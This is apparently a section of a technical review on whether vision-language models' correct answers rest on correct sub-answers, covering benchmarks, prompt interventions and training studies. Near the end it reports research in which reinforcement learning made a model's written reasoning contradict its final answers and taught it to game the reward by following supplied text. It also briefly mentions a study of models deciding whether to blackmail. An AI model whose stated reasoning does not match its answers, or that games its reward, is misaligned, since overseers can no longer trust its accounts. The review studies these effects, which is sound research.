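Some structures are easier than others for everyone. People got 95.5% of the totals right for the smallest structures and 69.1% for the largest. Their accuracy also fell from 91.2% when no blocks were hidden to 67.3% when four or more were.

Rim and colleagues first allowed for this by comparing different respondents on the same picture. Those who got both the columns and the layers right were 56.0 points more likely to get the visible count right than those who didn't. For the hidden count, the difference was 49.7 points.

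Their second estimate also allows for each respondent's general ability. In outline, it fits

```
y = picture effect + respondent effect + β · x
```

where y is 1 if the visible count is right and 0 if not, and x is 1 if the columns and layers are right. The picture effect accounts for an easy picture and the respondent effect for a generally strong respondent, so β shows whether a respondent does better than usual on pictures where it also gets the prerequisites right.

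| | Same picture only | Same picture, allowing for the respondent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible count | +56.0 points | +20.2 points | 18.3 to 22.3 |
| Hidden count | +49.7 points | +15.7 points | 13.4 to 17.8 |

A clear difference remains, but it is well under half the first estimate. Without the people in the sample, the estimates are 19.5 and 21.0 points, so they don't explain the difference. Every model with enough variation to measure showed a positive connection. The intervals are probably a little too narrow because they treat different views of the same structure as independent.

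One limit of this result is that a model may see a particular picture well, for example because the edges of the blocks happen to be clear to it, and then answer every question about that picture correctly without using one answer to find another. Rim and colleagues accept this and call the evidence "associational".

The other limit matters more for this section's question: these estimates address the two hypotheses, so they connect columns and layers with the visible count, not with the total. For the total, the paper reports correlations that hold the picture constant but not the respondent. These are 0.545 with the visible and hidden counts together and 0.436 with the top-layer chain. Judging by how much the other estimates shrank, a good part of these correlations could also reflect the difference between strong and weak respondents.

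The benchmark's second target, mental rotation, provides a rough check. Models see two views of a structure and count the objects visible in one but not the other. Counting blocks in a single picture shouldn't require this skill, and mental rotation's correlation with the total is much lower, at 0.190. If general ability were the whole explanation, the two correlations should have been closer.

The check is less reassuring for individual respondents. In people and in four of the models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT, mental rotation was more closely related to the total than the top-layer chain was. The chain's higher overall correlation may therefore come mostly from comparing good respondents with bad ones. One could reasonably conclude that knowing what is in the top layer contributes little to getting the total right.

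### Making the blocks easier to see

Changing the picture gives better evidence of dependence than comparing answers, because the experimenter decides what changes. Rim and colleagues gave every block in some of the structures its own colour, making it much easier to see where one block ends and the next begins. Qwen, Gemini and Claude gave the correct total for 21.5–24.3% of these pictures, up from 14.3–16.5%.

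So the total depends on telling the blocks apart, at least for some pictures. But the three models still failed on more than three quarters of the coloured pictures, while people reached 82.1% with the ordinary colours. Either the models have other problems seeing the structure, or they see the blocks but miscount them. The coloured pictures don't show which, and the paper says perception and reasoning remain "partly entangled" in most of the sub-tasks.

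Changing the camera produced weaker and more puzzling evidence. A wide-angle lens close to the structure made the column and visible counts worse but the top-layer answers better. If models build the total from the visible count, the total should have got worse too, but its correlation with the camera settings was close to zero. The visible count may have worsened too little to affect the total, or the models may not have been using that count.

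### The same questions in other formats

If the connection between the counts and the total were a stable feature of a model, it should appear in whatever form the model has to answer. In the multiple-choice version with five options, it disappears. These are the shares of correct totals, where a random guess gets 20%:

| | Both counts right | Both counts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18% | 20% |
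| Gemini | 18% | 20% |
| GPT | 22% | 19% |
| Qwen | 21% | 20% |

The models' correct totals in this format look like guesses, so it would make no sense to ask which sub-skills they relied on. People got 87% of the totals right when both of their counts were right, so the questions were answerable.

The models did worse on the multiple-choice questions than their typed answers would suggest. If Claude could work out the total on 14.1% of the pictures and guessed among the five options on the rest, it would score about 31%, but it scored 20.0%. A model could have scored 28.7% without looking at the picture by always choosing the middle number, because the options tend to surround the correct one. Something about the format apparently stopped the models from using the counting ability they had.

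When the models chose from three options, where chance is 33%, the expected pattern partly returned. Claude got 51% of the totals right when both counts were right, Gemini 48% and GPT 42%. Qwen had resembled people most when it typed its answers, but it resembled them least here, because it got 38% of the totals right when both counts were right and 48% when only its visible count was right.

Some correct answers on the multiple-choice sub-tasks could come from elimination. Most of the wrong pictures show a typical mistake, but when two options were identical, the program replaced one with a random colouring. This happened to 22.4% of the wrong pictures, and random colourings may be easier to rule out than plausible mistakes.

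In a third format, image-editing models had to colour the blocks in the picture and write the total as a number. Qwen-Image-Edit got 12.0% of the totals right but coloured the visible blocks correctly on only 3.3% of the pictures, so at least 72% of its correct totals were unsupported by a correct colouring. This is weak evidence of poor counting, because a model can know how many blocks there are and still be unable to paint each one a different colour.

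With the picture held constant, the three image-editing models' totals were correct only 5.6 points more often when they coloured the visible blocks correctly, and 6.5 points more often when they coloured the hidden blocks correctly. Both links are much weaker than those among typed answers, so how strongly the total seems to depend on the sub-skills varies greatly with how the tester asks.

### Supplying the correct counts

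Rim and colleagues also gave three of the models the correct intermediate values and asked for the total again.

| | Picture only | With the correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.1% | 76.6% |

The total is by definition the sum of the visible and hidden blocks, so a model that has both counts, such as nine visible and two hidden, can answer eleven without the picture. The improvement therefore mainly shows that the models can add. It doesn't prove that they fail at the total because they lack the counts.

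The test shows what the paper calls "sufficiency at most". The correct counts are enough to produce the correct total, but the models may not use those counts when they have only the picture. Similarly, a person who can't work out a restaurant bill would get it right if someone told them the price of the food and the price of the drinks, but this wouldn't show how they had tried to do it before. The test also doesn't support the two hypotheses about columns and layers, since a model given the visible and hidden counts doesn't need either.

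The scores stop at about 80%, which is odd because the remaining step is so simple. One possible reason is that the answer to the hidden-block sub-task is too small whenever hidden blocks are stacked. If the models received that answer as the hidden count, addition would give the right total on about 82% of the pictures, only slightly more than Qwen and Gemini achieved. Nearly all of the remaining errors would then come from the supplied values rather than the models.

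The comparison also changes two things at once, because supplying the correct values makes the answer easier and gives the model a method. Supplying a false value would be more informative. If a stack has eleven blocks and the prompt says eight are visible and two are hidden, an answer of ten means the model followed the supplied counts, and an answer of eleven means it had some other way of finding the total.

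## What happens when supporting answers are supplied or falsified

The block-counting study did not establish whether the models used one answer to find another or simply saw some pictures more clearly than others. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* that comparing answers can't settle this. (This group, mostly at Google DeepMind, is not the one behind RAVEN-Bench.) A model's reply to a separate sub-question may not be the value it uses to answer the target question. Even if it is, finding both answers wrong doesn't show whether a correct sub-answer would have led to a correct target answer. They conclude that the experimenter has to set the sub-answer by writing it into the prompt, then check whether the target answer changes.

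### Three states for each prerequisite

The method has three steps:

1. Break a task into "unit tasks" that each test one capability, and draw an arrow from each prerequisite to the unit tasks that need its answer. The target is the last unit task in this graph.
2. Put each prerequisite in one of three states: its correct answer is in the prompt, a false answer is in the prompt, or the prompt doesn't mention it.
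3. Ask the model the target question in each state and record its accuracy.

When all the prerequisites of a unit task are in the same state, the model's accuracy on that task has one of three names:

| Name | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Natural capability (NC) | no answers to the prerequisites |
| Intrinsic capability (IC) | correct answers to all of them |
| Resilience capability (RC) | false answers to all of them |

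Natural capability (NC) is ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues treat the gain from NC to IC as the share of answers the model lost through mistakes in earlier steps, and they attribute the errors that remain at IC to a weakness in the unit task itself.

Two further scores measure how much a single prerequisite matters. The S-Score, for sufficiency, is the share of errors that disappears when the prompt contains the correct answer to that prerequisite and nothing else. The N-Score, for necessity, is the share of successes that disappears when the prompt contains every correct answer except that one:

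```
S-Score = (accuracy with only this answer − accuracy with no answers)
          ÷ (1 − accuracy with no answers)

N-Score = (accuracy with all answers − accuracy with all but this one)
          ÷ accuracy with all answers
```

A negative result counts as zero. Hu and colleagues also calculate both scores for other changes of state, such as replacing a correct answer with a false one.

In the main example, a model must order pictures from several cameras on a car by when they were taken. One prerequisite is identifying each picture's viewpoint. When the prompt contained the correct viewpoints, accuracy on the final ordering rose from 0.27 to 0.65. The S-Score is therefore (0.65 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.27), or 0.52, meaning that the viewpoints alone fixed about half of the errors. If accuracy were 0.80 with all five prerequisites in the prompt and 0.60 with only the viewpoints left out (both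 figures are invented), the N-Score would be (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ 0.80, or 0.25.

Supplying the answer to a prerequisite can fix many errors even if omitting it causes few. In a task about counting notes in sheet music, supplying the answer to one perception prerequisite fixed 51–59% of the errors, depending on the prerequisite. Omitting one answer while supplying all the others turned only 4–16% of successes into errors, so the other answers must have largely made up for the missing one. Replacing an answer with a false one turned 27–73% of successes into errors.

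### What correct answers changed

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, CADET, has 10 tasks, including adding up dice, finding the exit of a maze and explaining what caused a traffic event. The tasks break down into 46 unit tasks with over 33,000 questions. Human raters wrote the target questions and labelled the pictures, and a program turned the labels into sub-questions. The raters dropped 22% of the candidate items, some of them because an intermediate step had no clear answer, so the benchmark favours problems that break down neatly.

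The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, all of which now have successors. Thirty of the unit tasks have prerequisites. These are the average accuracies on them:

| Type of unit task | No answers (NC) | Correct answers (IC) | False answers (RC) | Errors removed by correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59.0% | 79.6% | 44.6% | 50% |
| Spatial | 55.6% | 67.1% | 43.9% | 26% |
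| Temporal | 46.0% | 61.4% | 41.4% | 29% |
| Cognitive | 40.6% | 72.1% | 44.5% | 53% |

Hu and colleagues give the last figure as 54%, which they calculated from rounded accuracies. Without help, the models did worst on cognitive tasks, but when the prompt included correct supporting answers, they did better on cognitive tasks than on spatial and temporal ones. The researchers conclude that mistakes in earlier steps lower scores on cognitive tasks more than bad reasoning does. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about abstract visual puzzles, where fixing perception produced large gains and better reasoning contributed less.

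Supplying correct supporting answers also narrowed the gaps between some models. On cognitive tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 59.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 47.8% without help, but 83.5% and 83.9% with those answers.

The result for cognitive tasks follows partly from how CADET defines them. It defines a cognitive task, such as counting or arithmetic, as one that operates on facts already extracted. Once those facts are in the prompt, the model may no longer need the picture. In the dice task, for example, one prerequisite is the number of dots on the top face of each die, so a model given those numbers only has to add them. Rim and colleagues' test with supplied block counts has the same limitation.

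#### The most useful prerequisite

Supplying only the most useful prerequisite gave 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. The most useful prerequisite was rarely the one the model did worst on. In tasks with many prerequisites, the most useful one gave 76% of the full gain, while the one with the lowest accuracy gave 36%.

This is a problem for benchmarks that take credit away for any failed sub-task, because the failed sub-task may hardly affect the target. But the 84% is probably a little too high, because the most useful prerequisite is defined as the one with the largest measured gain, and with about a hundred items per task, some of that gain will be luck.

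"One prerequisite" can also consist of many answers. CADET has 1,386 viewpoint questions for the 154 items in the camera task, or nine per item. A similar task about ordering street views has ten questions per item about which picture is closer to an object. Each item seems to have five pictures, so ten comparisons would cover every pair and rank all the pictures by distance. If the car drove steadily towards the object, that ranking would be the answer to the target question.

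### Reading an answer is different from working it out

The method assumes that a model that reads the correct sub-answer is in the same position as one that has worked it out. Hu and colleagues state this assumption and defend it by arguing that nobody can reliably observe whether a model has solved a sub-task internally. But text in a prompt may help a model for other reasons.

In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models simple logic problems. In a typical problem, the model is given a fact, "Bob is curious", and a rule, "Curious people are purple", and must work out what follows. The rule was always in text, but the fact could be in text, a simple diagram or speech. On average, the models got 96% right when the fact was in text, 81% when it was in a diagram and 80% when it was in speech.

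The models could reliably recognize the facts in all three forms, so poor perception doesn't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues think the models had trouble doing both recognition and reasoning in a single pass. Prompting the models to recognize the facts first and then reason with them mostly solved the problem.

Writing the fact into the prompt as text would therefore raise these models' accuracy by about 15 points even if they could already read the diagram. On CADET, such a gain would count as the result of a mistake in an earlier step.

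A supplied answer might also help by revealing how to solve the problem. To check this, Hu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma-4-31B the sub-questions without any answers:

| What the prompt contained | Average accuracy of the two models |
|---|---|
| Only the target question | 53% |
| The sub-questions without answers | 58% |
| The sub-questions with correct answers in text | 71% |
| The same, with boxes or paths drawn on the image where they apply | 74% |

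So the sub-questions alone account for about a quarter of the full gain. This is good evidence that the answers matter, but it doesn't show whether the models lacked the skills to find them.

Models can also fail to use correct information. In a test of conversations about videos, *OmniAssistBench* (2026) replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones before asking the next question. The models copied the short style of the correct answers but didn't benefit from their content. A model that scores low with correct answers in the prompt may therefore have ignored them. A low score doesn't necessarily show a weakness in the target skill, although the score's name, "intrinsic capability", suggests that it does.

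### Does intervention change the verdict?

Inserting answers is hardly worth the extra work if ordinary comparisons of answers lead to the same conclusions. The picture puzzles from Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues allow a rough check of whether they do, because the researchers also gave three of the models a correct description along with the picture, without revealing the rule or favouring any answer.

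Suppose a correct description has the same effect whether the model writes it or reads it. Each model's accuracy should then rise to the level it had already reached on the puzzles it described correctly by itself. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its figures are enough to calculate it:

| | Own description | Predicted with a correct description | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.8% | 52.0% | 48.3% |
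| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 69.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 90.7% | 88.0% |

The predictions are too high for all three models but fairly close for the two weaker ones. GPT-4o solved seven more puzzles with the supplied descriptions, compared with a prediction of about thirteen. One reason may be that the puzzles a model describes correctly are also easier to solve.

Even the actual gains may overstate how much bad descriptions had hurt the models' performance. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a model may benefit from being given text even if it had read the picture correctly.

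They didn't try this on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved puzzles about equally well whether their own descriptions were right or wrong. Nor did they supply false descriptions. If Claude still solved the puzzles after reading false descriptions, that would be much better evidence that it doesn't depend on the descriptions than its results on the 30 puzzles it happened to describe wrongly.

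### Why false answers sometimes help

Hu and colleagues put false answers in the prompt. All 12 models did worse on perception and spatial tasks with the false answers than without them. On cognitive tasks, 10 of the 12 did better. The average gain was four points, and the four models with the lowest cognitive scores gained 6 to 12 points. The other two models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, lost about two points and seven points, respectively.

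False answers may raise scores because each comes with its sub-question, which shows the model what to look for. The two models given sub-questions without answers gained up to six points on each type of task, while false answers raised their cognitive scores by about three points. The sub-questions alone could therefore explain the whole gain from false answers.

The false answers may also give models some useful information. For numerical sub-questions, Hu and colleagues chose a wrong number close to the right one, such as 4 instead of 5, because models would easily dismiss a number like 20. A model that would have answered 9 could do better after reading 4.

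The effect was strongest in a task where the model follows movement rules and reports what happens at each step. The prompt contained a history of all earlier steps. From about the fourteenth step on, a false history helped the models predict the next action about as much as a true one. Most of the benefit at those steps must have come from something other than correct information, perhaps from seeing how many steps had passed or what form the answer should take.

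### What this means for unsupported correct answers

If a model gives the right target answer even when every prerequisite in the prompt is false, it didn't rely on those prerequisites. Target answers therefore don't always depend on sub-answers, which weakens the case for taking away credit whenever a sub-answer is wrong.

A model that keeps its correct answer after being given a false supporting answer hasn't necessarily taken a shortcut, and may still need the sub-skill. If it is told that only eight blocks in a stack of eleven are visible and still answers 11, it may have found the total without counting the visible blocks. But it may also have ignored the false count, counted nine visible blocks and added two, using the skill that the sub-question tests.

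*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that models given a false caption often got the right answer by ignoring it and describing the image from scratch.

A tester could separate these cases by using only pictures where the model repeatedly gives the wrong visible count. If the model still gets the total right on these pictures when the prompt gives a false count, it is unlikely to be silently counting the visible blocks correctly. CADET's published averages can't provide this evidence because they don't match answers item by item.

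#### The false answer has to matter

The test also requires a false sub-answer that leads to a different target answer. If the prompt gives false counts of eight visible blocks and three hidden ones, their total is still the correct 11. A model that just added these numbers would answer correctly and appear to have ignored the false counts.

CADET picks its false answers at random from the possible ones, so a false answer may not change what the target answer should be. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a study of language models, avoids this by using only tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate values into the final answer, such as adding up the points on a marking sheet. Every change to the sheet then has a known effect on the total, and the researchers can check whether the model's answer changes to match.

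Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) may have run into this problem in *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*. For 100 questions about short videos, they inserted one false fact into the model's written reasoning, then let the model continue. When the false fact concerned an object in the first step, Keye-1.5-8B's reasoning followed it in 92 cases, yet 50 of its final answers were right.

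At least 42 correct answers would then have followed from reasoning that accepted a false fact. The false fact may often have been irrelevant to the answer, since a person can put down a cup or a glass for the same reason. The count is uncertain because each model had three attempts per question and the paper doesn't make clear how they were combined when calculating accuracy. Zhu and colleagues say that most correct answers came from models that silently ignored the false fact, a claim that doesn't fit these figures.

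#### Models can be talked out of what they see

*Seeing Is Not Checking* has a stricter design. Every false statement implies a particular wrong answer, and each model is scored only on questions it had answered correctly both without help and with a true statement. The researchers put the statement at the start of the model's written reasoning, as if the model had written it. On questions about photographs, such as the color of a cap, the ten models were right 50% of the time after a false statement and 94% of the time after a neutral sentence. After a false statement, they did better on charts (69%) and on pictures of mathematics problems (78%) than on photographs.

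These models had shown they could see the color of the cap, so their failure after a false statement isn't evidence that they lacked the skill. They kept the right answer more often when the evidence was a written description instead of a photograph (86%), so part of the difficulty was checking a statement against an image.

Where the false statement appears matters as much as what it says:

| Correct answers about photographs after a false statement | In the model's reasoning | In the user's prompt |
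|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 84% | 37% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 17% | 64% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 15% | 62% |

Gemma looks the most resistant of the three in one column and the least resistant in the other. CADET puts its false answers in the prompt, so its resilience scores partly measure how readily a model accepts what a user tells it. A model that accepts a false count because the user supplied it may never rely on such a count when it answers without one supplied.

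The false answers also differ from the mistakes a model would make by itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared sentences written by researchers with sentences generated by the model, using text-only models making decisions such as whether to blackmail someone. The researchers' sentences had almost no effect on the decision when inserted into the reasoning. The models often ignored them because they didn't fit the surrounding text. Alternative sentences that the model had generated at the same point sometimes changed the decision completely. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their random false answers test how models handle a false premise and don't imitate natural errors.

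### The graph and the lower bounds

The designers still decide which prerequisites go into the graph, as they do in Spatial-IQ. Hu and colleagues use the same graph for every model and don't claim that it is complete. They argue that their scores remain valid because each comes from an actual run with known prompt contents. That is true, but the interpretation of the scores still depends on the graph. If a graph for judging ripeness included the color of a banana but not the spots on its skin, a model that overlooked the spots would seem bad at judging ripeness, even when given the color.

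Experiments can show that a listed prerequisite makes little difference, which a list of sub-tasks alone can't do, but they can't reveal a prerequisite that nobody listed.

The N-Score and S-Score are lower bounds, so a low score can understate a sub-answer's effect. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right without help. Supplying one sub-answer corrects 20 of its 50 errors but makes 10 of its right answers wrong, so it now gets 60 right. The S-Score is (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.2, although the sub-answer fixed 40% of the errors. If it had made 20 right answers wrong, the score would have been zero.

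Correct information can make answers worse. *Representing the Unseen* (2026) asked models what a scene would look like from a position they hadn't seen, then gave them the true view from that position. Accuracy rose by around 10 points overall, but GPT-6.1-sol's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 58.2% on questions about which object was farthest away. Its S-Score on those questions would be zero, even though the extra view changed its answers.

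## What training on final answers teaches, and what sub-skill training changes

Putting sub-answers into a prompt shows how a trained model uses them, but not why its own sub-answers were wrong. One possible cause is training that rewards only the final answer. If that is the cause, training a model on final answers alone should produce unsupported correct answers, and teaching it the sub-skills too should remove most of them.

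### How wrong digits can give right sums

The theory comes from neuro-symbolic learning, where a neural network reads facts off an image and a fixed rule turns those facts into an answer. In a standard test, the network labels two handwritten digits and the rule adds the labels. The network is trained on the correct sum but isn't given the correct digits. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for a network that fits its training answers as well as possible while assigning the wrong labels. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "shortcut", because the network still gets its answer by adding the two labels.

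A later survey, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), gives an example with only two training items. One shows a 4 and a 5, with the sum 9, and the other shows a 3 and a 2, with the sum 5. The network could learn these labels:

| Digit in the picture | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the network gives it | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Both training sums are correct, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, but every digit is wrong. More training on the same items wouldn't help, since the sums contain no error to correct.

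If the network labels each digit separately with a number from 0 to 9, ten pairs of labels add up to 9 and six add up to 5. That makes 60 possible labellings, of which one is correct. Further sums reduce the number, but only if they add information:

| Training sums | Labellings that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 |
| the same, with 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 |
| the same three, with 3 + 5 = 8 | 6 |
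| the same three, with 3 + 4 = 7 instead | 1 |

The sum 3 + 5 = 8 adds no information because it follows from the other three sums. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) also treats training sums as linear equations. One of its tasks had four equations for five unknown digits, and the networks often learned a solution that labelled a handwritten 4 as a 9, which looks similar.

For any task of this kind, Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts like this:

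```
shortcuts = labellings that give every training answer correctly − 1
```

The 1 is subtracted to exclude the correct labelling. If the result is zero, a network that fits the training answers perfectly must have learned the right labels. According to the survey, this holds if each image determines its digits, the digits determine the answer, and the rule doesn't let a network do equally well by splitting its confidence between labels that lead to different answers. The proof assumes unlimited data.

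Checking that no two labels can be swapped is not enough, because three or more can sometimes still be exchanged in a cycle, as *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows with a counterexample.

Even training on every possible combination of digits does not always prevent shortcuts. A network that looks at both digits together can label every pair that adds up to 9 as "0 and 9". In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three types of system on all the digit pairs and kept 30 runs of each that fitted the sums almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of each type's runs had learned a shortcut. No runs learned one when the network had to label each digit separately, because it then gives two 4s the same label, and the labels add up to 8 only if that label is 4.

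### Teaching the digits as well

When only 16 of the 100 pairs were available for training, labelling each digit separately no longer prevented shortcuts. One system scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. Adding some correct digit labels to its training raised the digit score only to 21.5. The other two systems reached 88.0 and 98.6 on the digits, but only when the researchers combined the digit labels with a penalty for overusing a few labels.

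Adding a second question about the same digits worked better. On a small set of digit pairs, all three systems scored about zero on the digits after training on sums alone, 38 to 78 after training on products alone, and 98 to 100 after training on both. Training on final answers can therefore teach the sub-skills if enough different questions depend on them.

On real driving scenes, a system trained only on the correct actions, such as stopping or turning left, scored 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the sub-skill of identifying the facts behind them, such as whether the road was clear. Training it on the facts too raised the sub-skill score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

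This theory is hard to apply to multimodal models because they differ from the systems it describes in two ways. Multimodal models have no fixed rule for combining sub-answers, and *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) finds that the number of possible shortcuts grows much faster when a system has to learn the rule too. On the other hand, multimodal models have usually learned words for digits and colors from other data before they are trained on a particular task. The theory shows that final answers can leave the sub-skills undetermined, but not how often this happens in multimodal models.

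It also complicates the use of interventions, because correcting a sub-answer can make a correct final answer wrong, even when the final answer depends entirely on the sub-answers. In the digit example, if an experimenter changed the network's label for the 4 from 3 to 4, the sum would change from 9, which is correct, to 10.

### Training on totals alone

Rim and colleagues tried final-answer training on a multimodal model. They used pictures of stacked cubes to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, in three ways:

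- on the correct total alone
- on a written solution that lists the correct sub-answers, then adds the visible and hidden blocks
- on the written solution, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several solutions and training favors the ones that earn a higher reward

The reward was

```
reward = 0.1 · (1 if the answer is in the required tags, otherwise 0)
       + 0.9 · max(0, 1 − size of the error ÷ max(correct total, 5))
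```

An answer without the tags received no reward. For a stack of eleven blocks, a tagged answer of 10 would receive a reward of about 0.92. Correct sub-answers received no separate reward.

These are the results for the larger model on the 3,000 benchmark pictures:

| | Untrained | Totals only | Written solutions | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total right | 2.9% | 40.1% | 46.7% | 62.6% |
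| Visible count right | 1.9% | 30.9% | 48.9% | 64.5% |
| Hidden sub-task right | 50.4% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Relation integrity, top-layer chain | 38.8% | undefined | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Relation integrity, visible count | 20.7% | 9.8% | 89.7% | 88.4% |
| Relation integrity, hidden count | 20.6% | undefined | 77.2% | 82.1% |

The model trained only on totals never correctly answered four of the sub-tasks: the number of layers, the direct supports, the other blocks below the top layer, and the hidden sub-task. Since it always failed the hidden sub-task, all its correct totals were unsupported. So training on final answers can produce correct answers with failed sub-skills.

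But the model repeated its total in answer to 88% of the sub-questions. Three of the four sub-tasks involve counting only part of the structure, so a correct total is never the right answer to them. Training on totals probably taught the model to answer every question about blocks with a total. The untrained model had passed the hidden sub-task on about half the pictures, perhaps mostly by answering zero, and training is unlikely to have destroyed its ability to do that. Rim and colleagues accept that the result concerns the model's responses and is not "evidence about internal computation".

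The high scores in the last two columns need similar caution because the models were not all tested the same way. The untrained and totals-only models answered each sub-question separately. The models trained on written solutions answered once per picture, and the researchers took the sub-answers from the numbered lines of that response. With reinforcement learning, about 90% of the model's correct totals came with correct visible and hidden answers, but those answers were all part of the same response, and the model might answer differently if asked each sub-question separately.

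Only the totals are comparable across all the models. Training on written solutions beat training on totals by 6.6 points for the larger model and by 1.1 points (40.8% against 39.7%) for the smaller one. Reinforcement learning then raised the smaller model's score to 50.7%.

### Was it the labels or the algorithm?

The best model differed from the totals-only model in two ways, because it had learned from written solutions and had also gone through reinforcement learning. Rim and colleagues separated the two with the smaller model. They taught one version with totals and another with written solutions, using the same pictures and answer tags, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. They varied how much of the training data went into each stage and tested the models on held-out pictures:

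| Data for the first stage / reinforcement learning | Totals only, before → after | Written solutions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 90% | 14.7% → 19.6% | 20.6% → 29.0% |
| 50% / 50% | 11.0% → 15.4% | 30.6% → 39.6% |
| 100% / 50% | 29.8% → 32.8% | 29.2% → 37.2% |

Training on written solutions gave better final results in every row, so the algorithm alone doesn't explain the difference. In the last row, the two versions were about equal until reinforcement learning, which added eight points to the version trained on written solutions and three to the other. The gap in the middle row may be unusually large, because the totals-only model did worse there than it did with a tenth of the data, although it went through that smaller set three times.

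The experiment doesn't show why the written solutions helped. They contain the sub-answers, but they also let the model write more before giving a total. Training another version on equally long solutions with the sub-answers shuffled between pictures would show which of these mattered.

Reinforcement learning made the larger model more likely to give the correct total on its first attempt, but it seems to have added few new solutions. On the held-out pictures, the share of correct first attempts rose from 36.5% after training on written solutions to 54.3% after reinforcement learning. The share of pictures with at least one correct total in ten attempts rose only from 88.8% to 89.9%.

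In a reverse experiment, the researchers trained the smaller model on written solutions with the final total blanked out. When they added the two numbers in the last line of its response, the sum was correct on 25.6% of the held-out pictures, compared with 29.2% when the training had included the totals. The model therefore learned most of what it needed for the total from the sub-answers. This is not very surprising, because the solutions still gave both the visible and the hidden count, and in nearly half of the training pictures nothing was hidden, so the visible count was the total.

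### SQuINT, an earlier repair

The idea of removing mismatches through training is older than these models. In 2020, Selvaraju and colleagues designed SQuINT on the assumption that a model should look at the same part of a picture for a question and its sub-question. Pythia, the system they trained, gives each region of an image an attention weight, so they could build this into the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

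```
loss = mean squared difference between the two sets of attention weights
     + 0.1 · error on the main answer, using the sub-question's attention
     + 1 · error on the sub-answer
```

When asked whether a man in one photograph was airborne, the original system attended to irrelevant parts of the image and wrongly answered "no". It did attend to his feet when asked whether they were on the ground. After SQuINT training, it attended to his feet for both questions and answered the main question correctly, without needing the sub-question at test time.

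SQuINT raised consistency by about five points, barely more than ordinary training on the same sub-questions without the attention term. Unlike ordinary training, SQuINT brought the attention for a main question and its sub-question closer together, raising the correlation from 0.71 to 0.75, but accuracy on the main questions rose by only 0.3 points.

### When the answer contradicts the reasoning

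Reinforcement learning left the block-counting model's sub-answers and totals in close agreement. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a February 2026 study from Apple, found that it can also leave a model's written reasoning and final answer in disagreement. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about counting and spatial relations. The model received a small reward for using the required format and a full reward only for a correct final answer. At intervals during training, a judge model checked whether the conclusion of the written reasoning matched the final answer.

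Accuracy rose during training, but the share of responses whose reasoning matched their answers generally fell, even on ordinary questions. Errors by the judge model probably don't explain the decline, since three judge models all agreed on 89–94% of responses in a related test. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers warn against relying on a single run.

To make the model resist misleading text, the researchers also added a true or false caption, or a true or false start to the reasoning, to 40% of the training questions. This helped the model cope with false captions, but its reasoning still became less consistent with its answers. When they rewarded correct answers only if the reasoning matched, the reasoning and answers stayed consistent. Combining both methods failed because the model could easily earn the full reward by following the added text when it was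 true, so it learned to do that and didn't learn to tell true text from false.

This study and the block-counting study measured different things, since reasoning can match the final answer even when a sub-answer is wrong, or contradict it when every sub-answer is right. The models were also trained differently. Rim and colleagues' model first learned to write solutions that ended in an addition, and a penalty during reinforcement learning kept it close to that way of answering. Either the earlier training or the penalty may explain why its answers stayed tied to its written steps.

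### Does a mismatch predict later failure?

In the digit example, the network's wrong labels give the right sum for both training pairs but would give the wrong sum for all eight other pairs of the same four digits. For instance, it would add two 4s and get 6. Marconato and colleagues point out in their survey that a shortcut does no harm while new data resemble the training data and the user needs only the final answer. It becomes dangerous when the rule changes. A self-driving car that labels pedestrians as red lights stops correctly for both, but an ambulance that uses the same network and is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency would drive on toward pedestrians.

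These predictions are so clear because the final answer is computed from the wrong labels. But a multimodal model that fails a separate sub-question may have reached its answer another way, which may or may not still work on new material.

The Apple study gives conflicting evidence on whether models whose reasoning contradicts their answers are easier to mislead. Among five open models, the ones most resistant to misleading text were also the most inconsistent. That is partly to be expected if their answers don't depend much on their written reasoning, since false reasoning then does less damage. But three closed models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were both more resistant and more consistent than the open ones.

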